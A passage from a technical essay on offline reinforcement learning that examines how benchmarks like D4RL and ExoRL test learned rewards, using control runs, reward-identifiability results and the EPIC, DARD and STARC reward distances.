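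Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of learning the reward, and the resulting policies performed about equally well on average. The reward models differed widely, however, in how well they predicted new preferences. In one comparison, their own method had an average log-likelihood of −0.255, while dropout, a common alternative, had −0.721, slightly worse than the −0.693 expected from guessing each preference with equal odds. They note that reward accuracy and policy performance often don't match in this field. Averaging over all 12 tasks may also hide differences, because tasks with little headroom pull the methods' scores together. Averaging only the tasks whose reference lines are far apart would be more informative.

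### One dataset, several rewards

A stronger design keeps the recorded transitions and changes the task. Suppose researchers label one dataset with $K$ different true rewards and train a policy for each. BC ignores the labels, so it produces the same policy every time. If $J_k(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ on task $k$, then

$$\max_\pi\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K J_k(\pi)\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\max_\pi J_k(\pi)$$

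The left side is the best average any single policy can achieve, and the right side is the best average when each task has its own policy. If the tasks conflict, the gap is large and imitation can't close it, however good the recorded behaviour is. For example, suppose each of the four tasks is to stay in a different corner of a square, and success scores 1,000 and failure 0. A policy that always goes to the same corner averages 250, while a learner that uses the rewards could average 1,000. Pessimism can't close the gap either, unless the labels or the episode endings differ between tasks in a way that reveals the goal.

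The ExoRL datasets suit this design. Their recordings come from exploration algorithms, which try to visit unfamiliar states rather than perform a task. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) uses ExoRL to train agents that receive their task only after training. Each agent learns a set of state features and a family of policies from data without rewards. When given a reward function, the agent approximates the function as a weighted sum of the features and uses the weights to select a policy.

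The table shows average returns over four seeds for the walker and for two of the cheetah's tasks. FB and PSM are earlier methods of learning the features, and RLDP is Jajoo and colleagues' method. The features in the last column come from an untrained network.

| Task | FB | PSM | RLDP | Untrained features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 918 | 900 | 890 | 392 |
| Walker, walk | 779 | 876 | 780 | 194 |
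| Walker, run | 381 | 451 | 334 | 75 |
| Walker, flip | 977 | 621 | 493 | 132 |
| Cheetah, walk | 605 | 577 | 593 | 148 |
| Cheetah, walk backward | 630 | 818 | 822 | 273 |

All four walker tasks use the same recordings, so the differences in behaviour come from the reward. But a single running policy could do well at standing, walking and running, since a walker that runs well is also upright and moving faster than walking pace. Only the flip task conflicts with the other three. The cheetah's forward and backward tasks make a clearer comparison because no policy can do well on both.

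The agents in the untrained-features column do badly because their features are poor. They still receive the true reward when they select a policy, so the column is not a control run. Measuring headroom would require giving each agent an uninformative reward or evaluating the policy for one task on all the others.

Researchers could test inverse reinforcement learning by collecting expert demonstrations for each task, learning a reward from each set, and labeling the same ExoRL file with each learned reward in turn. This test requires data that can support good performance on each task. Jajoo and colleagues show that the walker data can do so for standing, walking and flipping. Running is less suitable because its returns are low even with the true reward.

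Few D4RL files would work the same way. HalfCheetah's medium data come from one policy that runs forward, so they contain little that would help an agent learn to run backward. Maze2D is an exception, since researchers could move the goal and recompute the rewards.

### OGBench and other successors

OGBench is a benchmark for goal-conditioned offline RL, in which an agent is given a goal as input and must reach it. According to Omi and colleagues, it has 85 datasets in eight types of environment and tests abilities such as stitching and long-horizon reasoning. Using the same recordings for different goals would give it the advantage of the ExoRL design. But a reward-learning test would have to hide the goal from the policy, because an imitation policy that knows the goal might reach it without any reward. If episodes end at the goal, the negative-constant control is needed here too.

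Omi and colleagues also describe D5RL, a proposed successor to D4RL that combines scripted, teleoperated and play-style behaviour. Play-style data should leave the learner more choice than demonstrations of a single task. This is a judgement about the design of both benchmarks, and control runs would have to confirm it.

The results on Minari's data are less encouraging, because ACT did best overall on the 57 continuous-control datasets even though it ignores the reward. For Atari games, Omi and colleagues collected new data with 100,000 states per game. BC restricted to the best trajectories came first and ordinary BC second, ahead of CQL, the Decision Transformer and BCQ, all trained with the true reward. On average, those three learners therefore fail step 2 of the selection procedure on the Atari data, though individual games could still pass.

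The results for individual groups of datasets are more encouraging. BCQ was the best algorithm in PointMaze, Minari's counterpart to Maze2D, and IQL had the highest interquartile mean on the MuJoCo robots. Both algorithms use rewards, so these datasets are better places to look for a benefit from using them.

### Settings that change the headroom

Every run must treat episode endings the same way, because deleting the falls ruined some of Li and colleagues' policies even when they were trained with the true reward.

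Rescaling rewards can change a control without anyone noticing. Choi and colleagues rescale all rewards, including the wrong ones, to lie between 0 and 1. This is harmless when episodes have equal lengths. But Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, and rescaling would make the negated reward positive at almost every step, so the learner would have a reason to stay upright rather than fall.

Constant rewards cause a different problem, because both this method and Dong and colleagues' rescaling divide by a range. In this method, the range is zero whenever the labels are constant. Dong and colleagues use the range of trajectory totals, which is zero for constant labels on HalfCheetah because every episode has the same length. In either case, researchers have to choose the constant by hand and report it.

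Random labels on HalfCheetah also need care, because the total of 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 varies little from one episode to the next. In a file of 1,000 episodes, the highest and lowest totals would differ by about 60. Scaling that range up to 1,000, without the exponential step, would multiply the noise by about 17.

A dataset with little headroom for one learner can have more for a stronger one. On HalfCheetah's medium data, IQL's headroom was only about 8 points in Li and colleagues' experiment. ReBRAC scored much higher with the true reward in Dong and colleagues' tests. They didn't run the controls, but if ReBRAC's controls scored in the low forties, as IQL's did, its headroom would be more than 20 points.

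The tuning budget can matter more than any of these choices. Omi and colleagues tried about 200 configurations for most pairs of algorithm and dataset. In 92% of the pairs they examined, and 83% after they removed outliers, scores varied more between configurations than between random seeds. Low variation between seeds therefore doesn't prove that the headroom is real, because another configuration might raise the control score by more than that variation.

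Tuning also changed how the algorithms ranked. IQL overtook BCQ on the 49 datasets where Omi and colleagues compared tuned models with published settings, and BC rose from the bottom of earlier rankings to near the middle. A study that tunes the learner on the true reward but leaves BC and the controls at default settings will tend to overestimate the headroom.

Most of the improvement in continuous control came within 25 to 50 configurations. With 25 configurations for each of six rewards (true, zero, two constants, random and negated), the check takes 150 training runs per dataset. Running the configuration chosen for each reward on five new seeds adds 30, for a total of 180. On HalfCheetah, a constant is equivalent to zero for most learners, so the two constants can be dropped, which reduces the total to 120.

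Omi and colleagues also tested averaging the best quarter of the configurations, which takes less compute than running the extra seeds. In continuous control, this gave almost the same summary scores as retraining with new seeds. Using this average for both the true reward and the controls would keep a single lucky configuration from determining the headroom.

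## What a high policy score shows about a learned reward

Papers that test a learned reward on D4RL usually conclude that the reward is good because the policy trained on it scores well in the simulator. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, and point out that a wrong reward can pass this test and a right one can fail it. On many D4RL datasets, the control runs show that the score hardly depends on the reward. Even where it does, quite different rewards can lead to the same policy.

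A result supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Call a reward informative if it carries information about the task. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{informative}\mid\text{score})}{\Pr(\text{uninformative}\mid\text{score})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{score}\mid\text{informative})}{\Pr(\text{score}\mid\text{uninformative})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{informative})}{\Pr(\text{uninformative})}$$

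On Hopper's medium data, ATAC scores 84.8 with the true reward and 92 to 94 with zero or random rewards. If it scores 92 with a learned reward, that result is no more likely with an informative reward than with an uninformative one, so it shouldn't raise confidence in the learned reward. In a maze, where policies trained without a reward rarely stay near the goal, a high score would be strong evidence that the reward is informative. To show that the reward is right, a test would also have to rule out rewards that are informative but wrong.

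### The share of headroom

A learned reward's score is easier to interpret as a position between the control score and the true-reward score:

$$\text{share of headroom}=\frac{\text{learned}-\text{control}}{\text{true}-\text{control}}$$

All three scores must come from the same learner and dataset, and the control is the best run with an uninformative reward. A share of 0 means the learned reward did no better than an uninformative one, and a share of 1 means it did as well as the true reward. Shares above 1 are possible because some rewards are easier to learn from than the true one. A negative share means the learned reward produced a lower score than the control.

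Shin and colleagues don't report this share, but their published averages are enough to calculate it. In these runs the true return decided which of two recorded segments was better, and AWR trained on the resulting reward. They report scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and AWR with the true reward gets 100, so the control returns need converting to the same scale. In the small maze (Maze2D umaze), the better control is the average reward, with a return of 56.5:

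$$100\times\frac{56.5-49.5}{104.4-49.5}\approx 12.8$$

The learned reward scores 93.5, so its share of the headroom is

$$\frac{93.5-12.8}{100-12.8}=\frac{80.7}{87.2}\approx 93\%$$

The table shows the same calculation for eight datasets. All the learned rewards come from the query method that Shin and colleagues recommend, which selects the pairs on which several reward networks disagree most. Every score is an average over only three seeds.

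| Dataset | Best control | Learned reward | Headroom | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D umaze | 12.8 | 93.5 | 87.2 | 93% |
| Maze2D medium | −11.5 | 86.4 | 111.5 | 88% |
| Flow merge, random | −72.5 | 89.0 | 172.5 | 94% |
| HalfCheetah random | 80.0 | 113.7 | 20.0 | 169% |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 95.4 | 100.0 | 4.6 | 100% |
| HalfCheetah medium | 97.5 | 103.0 | 2.5 | 220% |
| Hopper medium | 103.6 | 93.6 | −3.6 | undefined |
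| HalfCheetah expert | 105.7 | 176.4 | −5.7 | undefined |

The scores for the small maze and Hopper's medium data are almost identical, at 93.5 and 93.6. In the maze, the score is good evidence that the learned reward is informative. On Hopper, AWR scores ten points higher with a constant reward, so the score is no evidence that the learned reward is informative. The formula would give a share of about 280% for Hopper because both differences are negative, but the share is meaningful only when the headroom is positive.

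The Hopper reward may well be good, even though the policy score can't show it. In a separate check, the learned reward correctly predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences on Hopper, compared with 91.6% in the small maze.

The headroom on HalfCheetah's medium data is positive but only 2.5 points. The five query methods that Shin and colleagues compared score between 94.4 and 103.0 on this dataset, which corresponds to shares from −120% to 220%. The highest share would be about 120% if the true-reward average had been 2 points higher, and over 1,000% if it had been 2 points lower, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

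A rough formula shows how much headroom a useful share needs. Let $H$ be the headroom and $p$ the share, and suppose each of the three averages has a standard error of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is small compared with $H$, the standard error of the share is about

$$\frac{\sigma}{H}\sqrt{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

or $1.4\,\sigma/H$ when the share is close to 1. Shin and colleagues give no measure of spread. If the seeds had a standard deviation of 6 points, $\sigma$ would be 3.5, and the small maze's share would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. For HalfCheetah's medium data the formula gives more than 300 points, which is too large for the approximation to hold and shows only that the share is worthless.

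Averaging shares over datasets makes this worse, since the noisiest share can dominate. The plain average for the small maze and HalfCheetah medium is about 155%. Dividing the total gain by the total headroom gives 96%, because the maze then gets most of the weight.

The scale can also make small differences look large. The 20 points of headroom on HalfCheetah's random data are only half a point on D4RL's own scale. On HalfCheetah's expert data, the learned reward's score of 176.4 is 76 points above the true reward's, but it is only about 11 on D4RL's scale, where BC gets 93. That score is also an average that depends heavily on one seed. The interquartile mean, which gives the middle of the three seeds two-thirds of the weight, is only 127.3.

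Shin and colleagues also learned rewards from human judgements, so the labels did not use the simulator's reward. Six people each compared 100 pairs of segments to teach an agent the goal in the medium maze. With 15 comparisons chosen from the pooled answers, AWR reached a return of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the true reward and 34.5 for the best control. The learned reward thus closed 88% of the gap between the best control and the true reward, the same share as with simulated preferences.

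The share of headroom recovered can also be estimated for some of the reward-labelling results. On HalfCheetah, BC approximates IQL with a constant reward, so it can stand in for the control in Dong and colleagues' experiment. By this estimate, segment matching recovers 99% of the headroom on medium-expert data, 72% on medium-replay and 16% on medium. The weak result on medium data is not visible in the method's locomotion total, which almost equals the total for the true reward. Dong and colleagues also used the true return to choose the demonstration, so even a high share shows only that the labels contain information about the task, not that the method inferred it from behaviour.

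### Many rewards for one behaviour

The small maze's true reward decreases smoothly with distance from the goal, but a reward of 1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere might produce much the same policy. A share of 93% therefore doesn't mean the learned reward is 93% correct.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called this problem degeneracy. A large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal, and the set always includes a reward of zero everywhere. They suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. This excludes the zero reward, but the preference for clear separation comes from the researcher, not from the demonstrations. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes trivial ambiguities, such as constant rewards and changes of scale, from the more serious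 problem that two substantially different rewards can both explain the same behaviour.

Gleave and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a positive scale factor and a term of the form $b(s)-\gamma b(s')$, known as potential shaping, where $b$ is any bounded function of the state. Over $T$ steps, most of the shaping terms in the discounted return cancel, leaving $b(s_0)-\gamma^T b(s_T)$. If the task never ends, the second term shrinks to zero, and the first term depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't influence. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies, whatever the environment's dynamics.

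Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case, with $b=c/(1-\gamma)$, so it makes no difference in a task that never ends. It does make a difference on Hopper, where a fall ends the episode. For $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, $b$ is 100 in every state. If $b$ is zero after a fall, correct shaping would add 100 to the reward for the step on which the robot falls, and the discounted total of the added rewards would be exactly 100, however long the robot lasted. Adding 1 to every reward in a D4RL file adds only 1 on that step, so the total grows the longer the robot stays upright, which gives it an incentive to do so.

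Preferences often can't determine this constant. In the model that Shin and colleagues use, the probability of preferring segment $B$ to segment $A$ is

$$\frac{e^{\hat R(B)}}{e^{\hat R(A)}+e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

where $\hat R$ is the sum of the learned rewards in a segment. If the segments have equal lengths, adding a constant to every step multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels. Two rewards can thus predict every preference equally well although one encourages Hopper to survive and the other encourages it to fall.

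*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows how much the reward can still vary when the researcher knows the dynamics and the expert's exact action probabilities, and the expert is optimal in the entropy-regularised sense. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ unknowns. The policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The researcher can therefore assign any value to each state and still find a reward that fits the policy. In a grid with 25 states and 3 actions, perfect knowledge of the policy leaves 25 of the reward's 75 unknowns free.

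*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers continuous states and actions, which D4RL's robots have. For fixed dynamics and starting states, behaviour identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward for events the optimal policy never produces. A reward learned from an expert that never falls could therefore assign almost any value to lying on the ground.

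Two rewards can also have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this is possible in every task except one with a single state and two actions. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the agent goes there and its policy looks perfect. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. The order of the lower-ranked policies matters in offline RL too, because the available data may not be enough to learn the best policy.

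### What limited data leave open

All these results assume that the researcher knows what every action leads to. An offline dataset records the outcomes of only some actions. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study what such data can reveal when the expert is deterministic and the numbers of states and actions are finite. They sort rewards into three groups:

- rewards that make the expert optimal whatever the unrecorded actions do
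- rewards that can't make the expert optimal, whatever the unrecorded actions do
- rewards that make the expert optimal under some of the possible outcomes but not others.

Suppose a robot always turns left at a junction, and a candidate reward gives 10 for entering a certain room and 5 for what lies to the left. The robot isn't optimal under this reward if turning right leads to the room, but it may be if the room is unreachable. Nobody can tell which is the case when no recording shows a right turn. Lazzati and colleagues prove that even unlimited data from the same policies can't further shrink the set of rewards that the data can neither rule out nor confirm. No rewards remain undecided if the data cover every state and action.

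A reward that explains the expert's demonstrations is easy to find, so learning one is hardly an achievement. Lazzati and colleagues note that a reward of 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other always works. Adding 1 to this reward gives essentially the SQIL label, which is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for everything else.

Data from the expert alone are especially limiting. Lazzati and colleagues show that any reward certain to explain such data must give the expert's action at least as much reward as any other action in the same state. Such a reward can't describe an expert that gives up some reward now for more later, such as a robot that slows down to avoid a fall. They conclude that IRL then comes close to behavioural cloning. Adding data from a policy that tries other actions can avoid this problem, because the dataset then records what those actions lead to.

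An even wider range of rewards can pass the D4RL test because the learner is pessimistic. A policy that stays within the data never receives the rewards assigned elsewhere. Li and colleagues explain that a training reward can work if it ranks the policies within the data support much as the true reward does, even if the two disagree everywhere else. For example, a reward could match the true one on every recorded Hopper transition but give 1,000 per step for rolling along the ground. If no recorded trajectory includes rolling, a sufficiently pessimistic learner won't try it, and the policy will score as well as one trained on the true reward.

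A high share of headroom therefore shows that, among the policies this learner could find in this dataset, the learned reward favoured one that also does well on the true reward. It does not show that the learned reward is right.

### If only the policy matters

Someone who only wants a robot to walk may not care whether the learned reward is correct. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes computing a policy as the main use of a learned reward. For that use, ambiguity about the reward does no harm as long as all the rewards that remain possible lead to equally good policies. On this view, reward-insensitivity is an advantage, because a mistake in the reward won't ruin the policy.

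Good rewards are hard to specify in many applications, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that offline RL can sometimes work without one. They propose collecting or filtering data so that staying within it leads to the desired behaviour, with an imperfect reward as further guidance. They also see an ethical benefit, because an algorithm that stays close to good examples might not need examples of failure. RL is usually thought to need both, but collecting failures may mean harming patients or producing hateful speech.

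This argument is sound for a fixed task in an unchanged environment. But it supports careful data collection and pessimistic algorithms rather than the learned reward. If zero rewards produce an equally good policy, the user can skip reward learning. Li and colleagues warn that data bias can give some algorithms a hidden advantage on benchmarks, and they recommend training with wrong rewards to detect it. They leave the study of learned rewards to future work.

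Relying on insensitivity is also much easier in D4RL than in practice, because researchers have a simulator and a true reward and can use them to check that the policy trained on zero rewards walks well. A hospital with no agreed measure of success can't run this check, so it would need another reason to believe that staying within its records leads to good treatment, such as knowledge of how doctors intervened when something went wrong.

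Insensitivity to the reward in offline training does not make a flawed reward safe to reuse. If a policy continues to learn online, it can move beyond the recorded data and find other behaviour that earns a high reward. A robot would then learn to roll on the ground if the reward for doing so were high enough. Retraining on a broader dataset carries a similar risk, since the new data may include behaviour that the old data excluded.

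One of the main reasons to learn a reward is to use it in a different environment. Lazzati and colleagues describe a reward as more transferable than a policy when the environment changes. The D4RL score comes from the environment that supplied the data, so it can't test whether a reward transfers. Gleave and colleagues cite an older result that if an addition to the reward isn't potential shaping, it completely changes the optimal policies for some reward and some environment. Two rewards can therefore pass the same Hopper test and lead to opposite behaviour on a robot with a different body.

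Lazzati and colleagues also want rewards that reveal an expert's intentions, so that people can explain and predict what the expert does. Reward-insensitivity is clearly a defect for this purpose. On Hopper's medium data, ATAC scores higher with the negated reward than with the true one. Anyone who inferred the designers' intentions from the higher-scoring reward would conclude that they wanted the robot to move backwards and waste energy.

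### When the score is low

A low score doesn't prove that the learned reward is wrong. As *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out, it is often unclear whether the reward was bad or the RL algorithm failed to find a good policy for it. On HalfCheetah's expert data, AWR gets a D4RL score of only 6 with the true reward, so a learned reward may be good even if the policy trained on it also scores 6 there.

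In Shin and colleagues' medium-maze results, the score for a learned reward depends heavily on the algorithm that trains the policy. Policies trained on rewards from the recommended query method score 86.4 with AWR but 33.1 with CQL. Another method, which chooses the questions expected to provide the most information, scores 71.0 with AWR and 115.4 with CQL. A researcher who used only CQL would have rejected the method that did best with AWR. Three seeds are too few to explain the reversal, but neither algorithm's scores can establish which method learns better rewards.

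Training the same learner on the true reward guards against part of this problem. But a learner can succeed with the true reward and still fail with a learned reward that expresses the same preferences in a less convenient form. Suppose a method recovers Hopper's reward exactly, apart from a constant of −5 per step, which preferences between segments of equal length can't rule out. A step worth 3.2 to the expert is then worth −1.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, running forever at that rate gives a return of −180, while falling after 20 steps gives about −33, so the learned reward favors falling. Adding the constant back might make the test succeed.

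The data can also prevent a correct reward from having any effect. Li and colleagues warn that offline RL can absorb racial, gender and other social biases from its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward may not easily correct them. Suppose doctors rarely offered a treatment to one group of patients, and a hospital relabels the old records with a reward that values every patient's recovery equally. A pessimistic learner will still assign a low value to treating that group, because the records contain too few cases to show what would happen. The policy would repeat the old pattern despite the fair reward.

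In such a case, the hospital needs different data more than a better reward. Li and colleagues recommend that people who publish datasets describe how they collected and cleaned them, so that others can judge whether the data suit offline RL.

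## Testing the learned reward itself

A policy's score depends on the dataset and the downstream learner as well as the reward, and either can produce a good score despite a bad reward. Some checks avoid this by examining the reward's values directly, or by training a policy on the reward in a setting where the recorded data no longer help. The check that takes the least compute requires no policy training, because the learned rewards can be compared with the true rewards, which D4RL files still contain.

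### Correlation with the true reward

*SynIL* (Tanaka, Kutsuzawa et al., 2026) measures how closely its learned rewards follow the true ones on nine D4RL datasets. The method uses no expert demonstrations and assumes that skilled movement is well coordinated, so a few patterns of joint motion can describe most of it. Neuroscientists call such coordination "synergy".

SynIL cuts each recording into windows of 200 steps and looks for the patterns that best summarise the states and actions in each window. If $R_n^2$ is the share of the variation that the best $n$ patterns explain, the window's score is

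$$\xi=\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}R_n^2\Big)+\eta\log\bar\sigma$$

Here $N$ is the number of patterns needed for a perfect description, and $\bar\sigma$ measures how much the states and actions vary. The second term stops a motionless robot from counting as perfectly coordinated. A network then learns a reward for each step so that the rewards in a window add up to $\xi$.

The table gives the correlation between the learned and true rewards, both summed over 200 steps, next to the policy scores.

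| Dataset | Correlation | BC | IQL, learned reward | IQL, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 0.996 | 60.9 | 90.9 | 87.0 |
| Hopper medium | 0.953 | 54.4 | 46.6 | 54.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 0.948 | 42.7 | 45.4 | 47.4 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 0.872 | 51.4 | 80.9 | 2.2 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 0.866 | 80.0 | 108.9 | 110.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 0.826 | 15.5 | 74.5 | 69.5 |
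| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 0.804 | 37.1 | 40.6 | 44.3 |
| Walker2d medium | 0.581 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 80.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 0.531 | 14.4 | 99.9 | 66.5 |

The correlation predicts the policy score poorly. Hopper's medium-replay data have the lowest correlation but the largest gain over BC, 85.5 points. Hopper's medium data have the second-highest correlation, and the policy does worse than BC. Across the nine datasets, the correlation and the gain over BC correlate at about −0.4, although nine datasets are too few to establish a negative relationship.

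Some of this mismatch is easy to explain. On Hopper's medium data, IQL gains nothing over BC even with the true reward, so the scores there can't show the benefit of an accurate reward. On medium-replay, a rough reward may be enough, or a positive constant might have done as well, but Tanaka and colleagues report no constant-reward run. The true-reward score of 2.2 on Hopper's medium-expert data must come from a failed run, since IQL scored 103.7 there in Dong and colleagues' experiment.

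The correlations are also somewhat inflated, because Tanaka and colleagues set $\eta$ by hand to maximize the correlation with the true reward. They acknowledge that this used information the method isn't supposed to have, though they used the same value for all the D4RL datasets.

### Why sums correlate so easily

A high correlation between summed learned rewards and summed true rewards may reflect only the length or speed of the trajectories. For example, if every episode in a Hopper file earned exactly 3 per step until the robot fell, a learned reward of 1 per step would add up to the episode's length and correlate perfectly with the true return.

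Windows of equal length remove this effect, but they can also exclude episodes that end in an early fall. Episodes in Hopper's medium-replay data last 197 steps on average, so many are too short to fill a 200-step window. SynIL's reward training and correlation both miss the worst behaviour in the dataset unless it pads these episodes.

Differences in speed remain. HalfCheetah's medium-expert file is half expert and half weaker behaviour, and the recorded averages imply that the expert half earns about 1,180 more per 200 steps. Suppose the sums within each half have a standard deviation of 100. A label that identified only the half a window came from would then have a correlation of

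$$\rho=\frac{590}{\sqrt{590^2+100^2}}\approx 0.99$$

with the true reward. SynIL's 0.996 on this file is therefore weak evidence that its reward measures speed in any finer way. The 0.948 on HalfCheetah's medium data means more, because a single policy recorded that file, although a few windows in which the robot trips could account for much of it.

Summing also hides when the reward arrives. If a network moved all the reward in a window to the window's last step, the sum would stay the same, but an offline learner would credit different actions.

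Gleave and colleagues found another flaw in using the correlation of episode returns to measure the distance between rewards. If episodes start in different states, adding a large enough shaping term can push the correlation close to 1 or −1 without changing the optimal policy. Windows cut from the middle of an episode nearly always start in different states, so the same problem can arise with them.

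A stricter check would subtract each trajectory's average from both rewards before correlating them step by step. A label that only separates good trajectories from bad ones would then score zero. Shaping can still distort the result, so it has to be removed first.

### EPIC

Subtracting one reward from another doesn't give a useful distance. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out that $R$ and $1000R$ can be very far apart even though they rank all policies identically, while $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ are close together but rank them in opposite orders.

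Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, to ignore scale and shaping. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a distribution of states, a distribution of actions, and a coverage distribution, which is the set of transitions on which to compare the rewards.
2. Convert each reward to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

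3. Find the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over the coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

In the second step, $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent draws from the chosen distributions. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving $s'$ and subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$. Both averages include any shaping term, so it cancels. A distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent on the coverage distribution, 1 means they are opposites, and about 0.71 means they are uncorrelated.

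Suppose a robot chooses at each step whether to be in a yard or at a dock, and the discount factor is 0.5. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends at the dock. The shaped reward adds $b(s)-\gamma b(s')$ to this, with $b=4$ at the dock and 0 in the yard. The robot gets the third reward for changing places.

| Move | True | Shaped | Changing places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard to yard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
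| Yard to dock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Dock to yard | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Dock to dock | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The shaped reward looks wrong, since it pays most for leaving the dock, and its plain correlation with the true reward is −0.24. But the shaped reward averages −0.5 for moves out of the yard, 3.5 for moves out of the dock and 1.5 overall. The standard form for moving from the dock to the yard is therefore

$$4+0.5(-0.5)-3.5-0.5(1.5)=-0.5$$

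The other three moves come to −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, in the table's order. The true reward has the same standard form, so the distance between the two rewards is 0. A robot trained on either reward would go to the dock and stay there.

A robot trained on the reward for changing places would move back and forth forever. That reward has a correlation of 0 with the true reward, so the distance between them is 0.71.

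### Coverage

Suppose the data contain only moves that start in the yard. The true reward and the reward for changing places agree on both of those moves, so the distance falls from 0.71 to 0. If the data come only from an expert, who goes to the dock and stays, the true reward is 1 on every recorded move, so the correlation is undefined because the true reward doesn't vary.

Gleave and colleagues showed the same effect in a maze. They built a reward called Mirage, which is identical to the true reward except near one spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. They compared it with rewards learned by regression on true reward values, from preferences, and with two versions of adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a policy and a reward together. Returns closer to zero are better.

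| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | Return, same maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
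| Mirage | 0.017 | <0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The Mirage reward looks almost perfect on expert data because the expert never goes near the false goal. But a policy trained on Mirage does about as badly as one trained on the worst AIRL reward. The problem shows up only on the mixture of random and expert behaviour.

A similar condition limits what EPIC can guarantee. Gleave and colleagues prove that the true return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

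$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the typical size of the true reward. $K$ must be large enough that, at every time step, no transition is more than $K$ times as likely under either optimal policy as in the coverage distribution. If the optimal policy makes a move that never appears in the data, no finite $K$ exists and the bound is uninformative. Even with $K=1$, the bound is smaller than a typical total return of $\lVert R\rVert_2/(1-\gamma)$ only if the distance is below 1/16, which requires a correlation above 0.992.

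A single D4RL file is a poor coverage distribution for comparing rewards. Combining a robot's random, medium-replay and expert files is easy because they share the same format, and the combined data includes falls and stumbles as well as good running. The reward should be learned from one file, and its distance from the true reward should be computed on all of them.

Hopper and Walker2d need one more adjustment. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that EPIC ignores constant shifts in the reward, but these shifts matter on both robots because a fall ends the episode. Treating "fallen" as a permanent state with zero reward would make the shift affect the EPIC distance, provided that the coverage distribution includes this state.

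### DARD and STARC

EPIC's standard form averages over pairs of states drawn independently, and most of those pairs are transitions that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A hand-written reward can still give such transitions a sensible value, but a neural network trained on real transitions can't be relied on to do so.

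Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses a model of the environment to draw next states that the robot could plausibly reach:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

$S'$ now follows from $s$, and $S''$ from $s'$. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

In a simulated reaching task, a reward learned by regression produced a policy with a return of 82.3, against 82.4 for the true reward. A reward learned from preferences produced only 32.8. The EPIC distance from the true reward, computed with random data, was nevertheless smaller for the preference reward (0.165) than for the regression reward (0.182). The DARD distance ranked them correctly, with 0.050 for regression and 0.064 for preferences. In most cases, DARD distances computed with a learned model of the environment were nearly the same as those computed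 with the simulator, so researchers could in principle compute DARD from D4RL files alone.

DARD works badly when all the moves available from a state earn almost the same reward, because it then compares mostly noise. Wulfe and colleagues give robots with short time steps and smooth rewards as an example. DARD may well have this problem with the forward-speed rewards of D4RL's three robots.

Skalse and colleagues propose a family of distances called STARC. One version starts from the value $V^\pi$ of any fixed policy and computes

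$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]-V^\pi(s)$$

$c(R)$ is the advantage of an action, or how much better the action is than what the fixed policy would do on average. STARC then divides $c(R)$ by its overall size and measures the distance between the results for two rewards. This distance ignores shaping and also how a reward is spread over an action's possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same.

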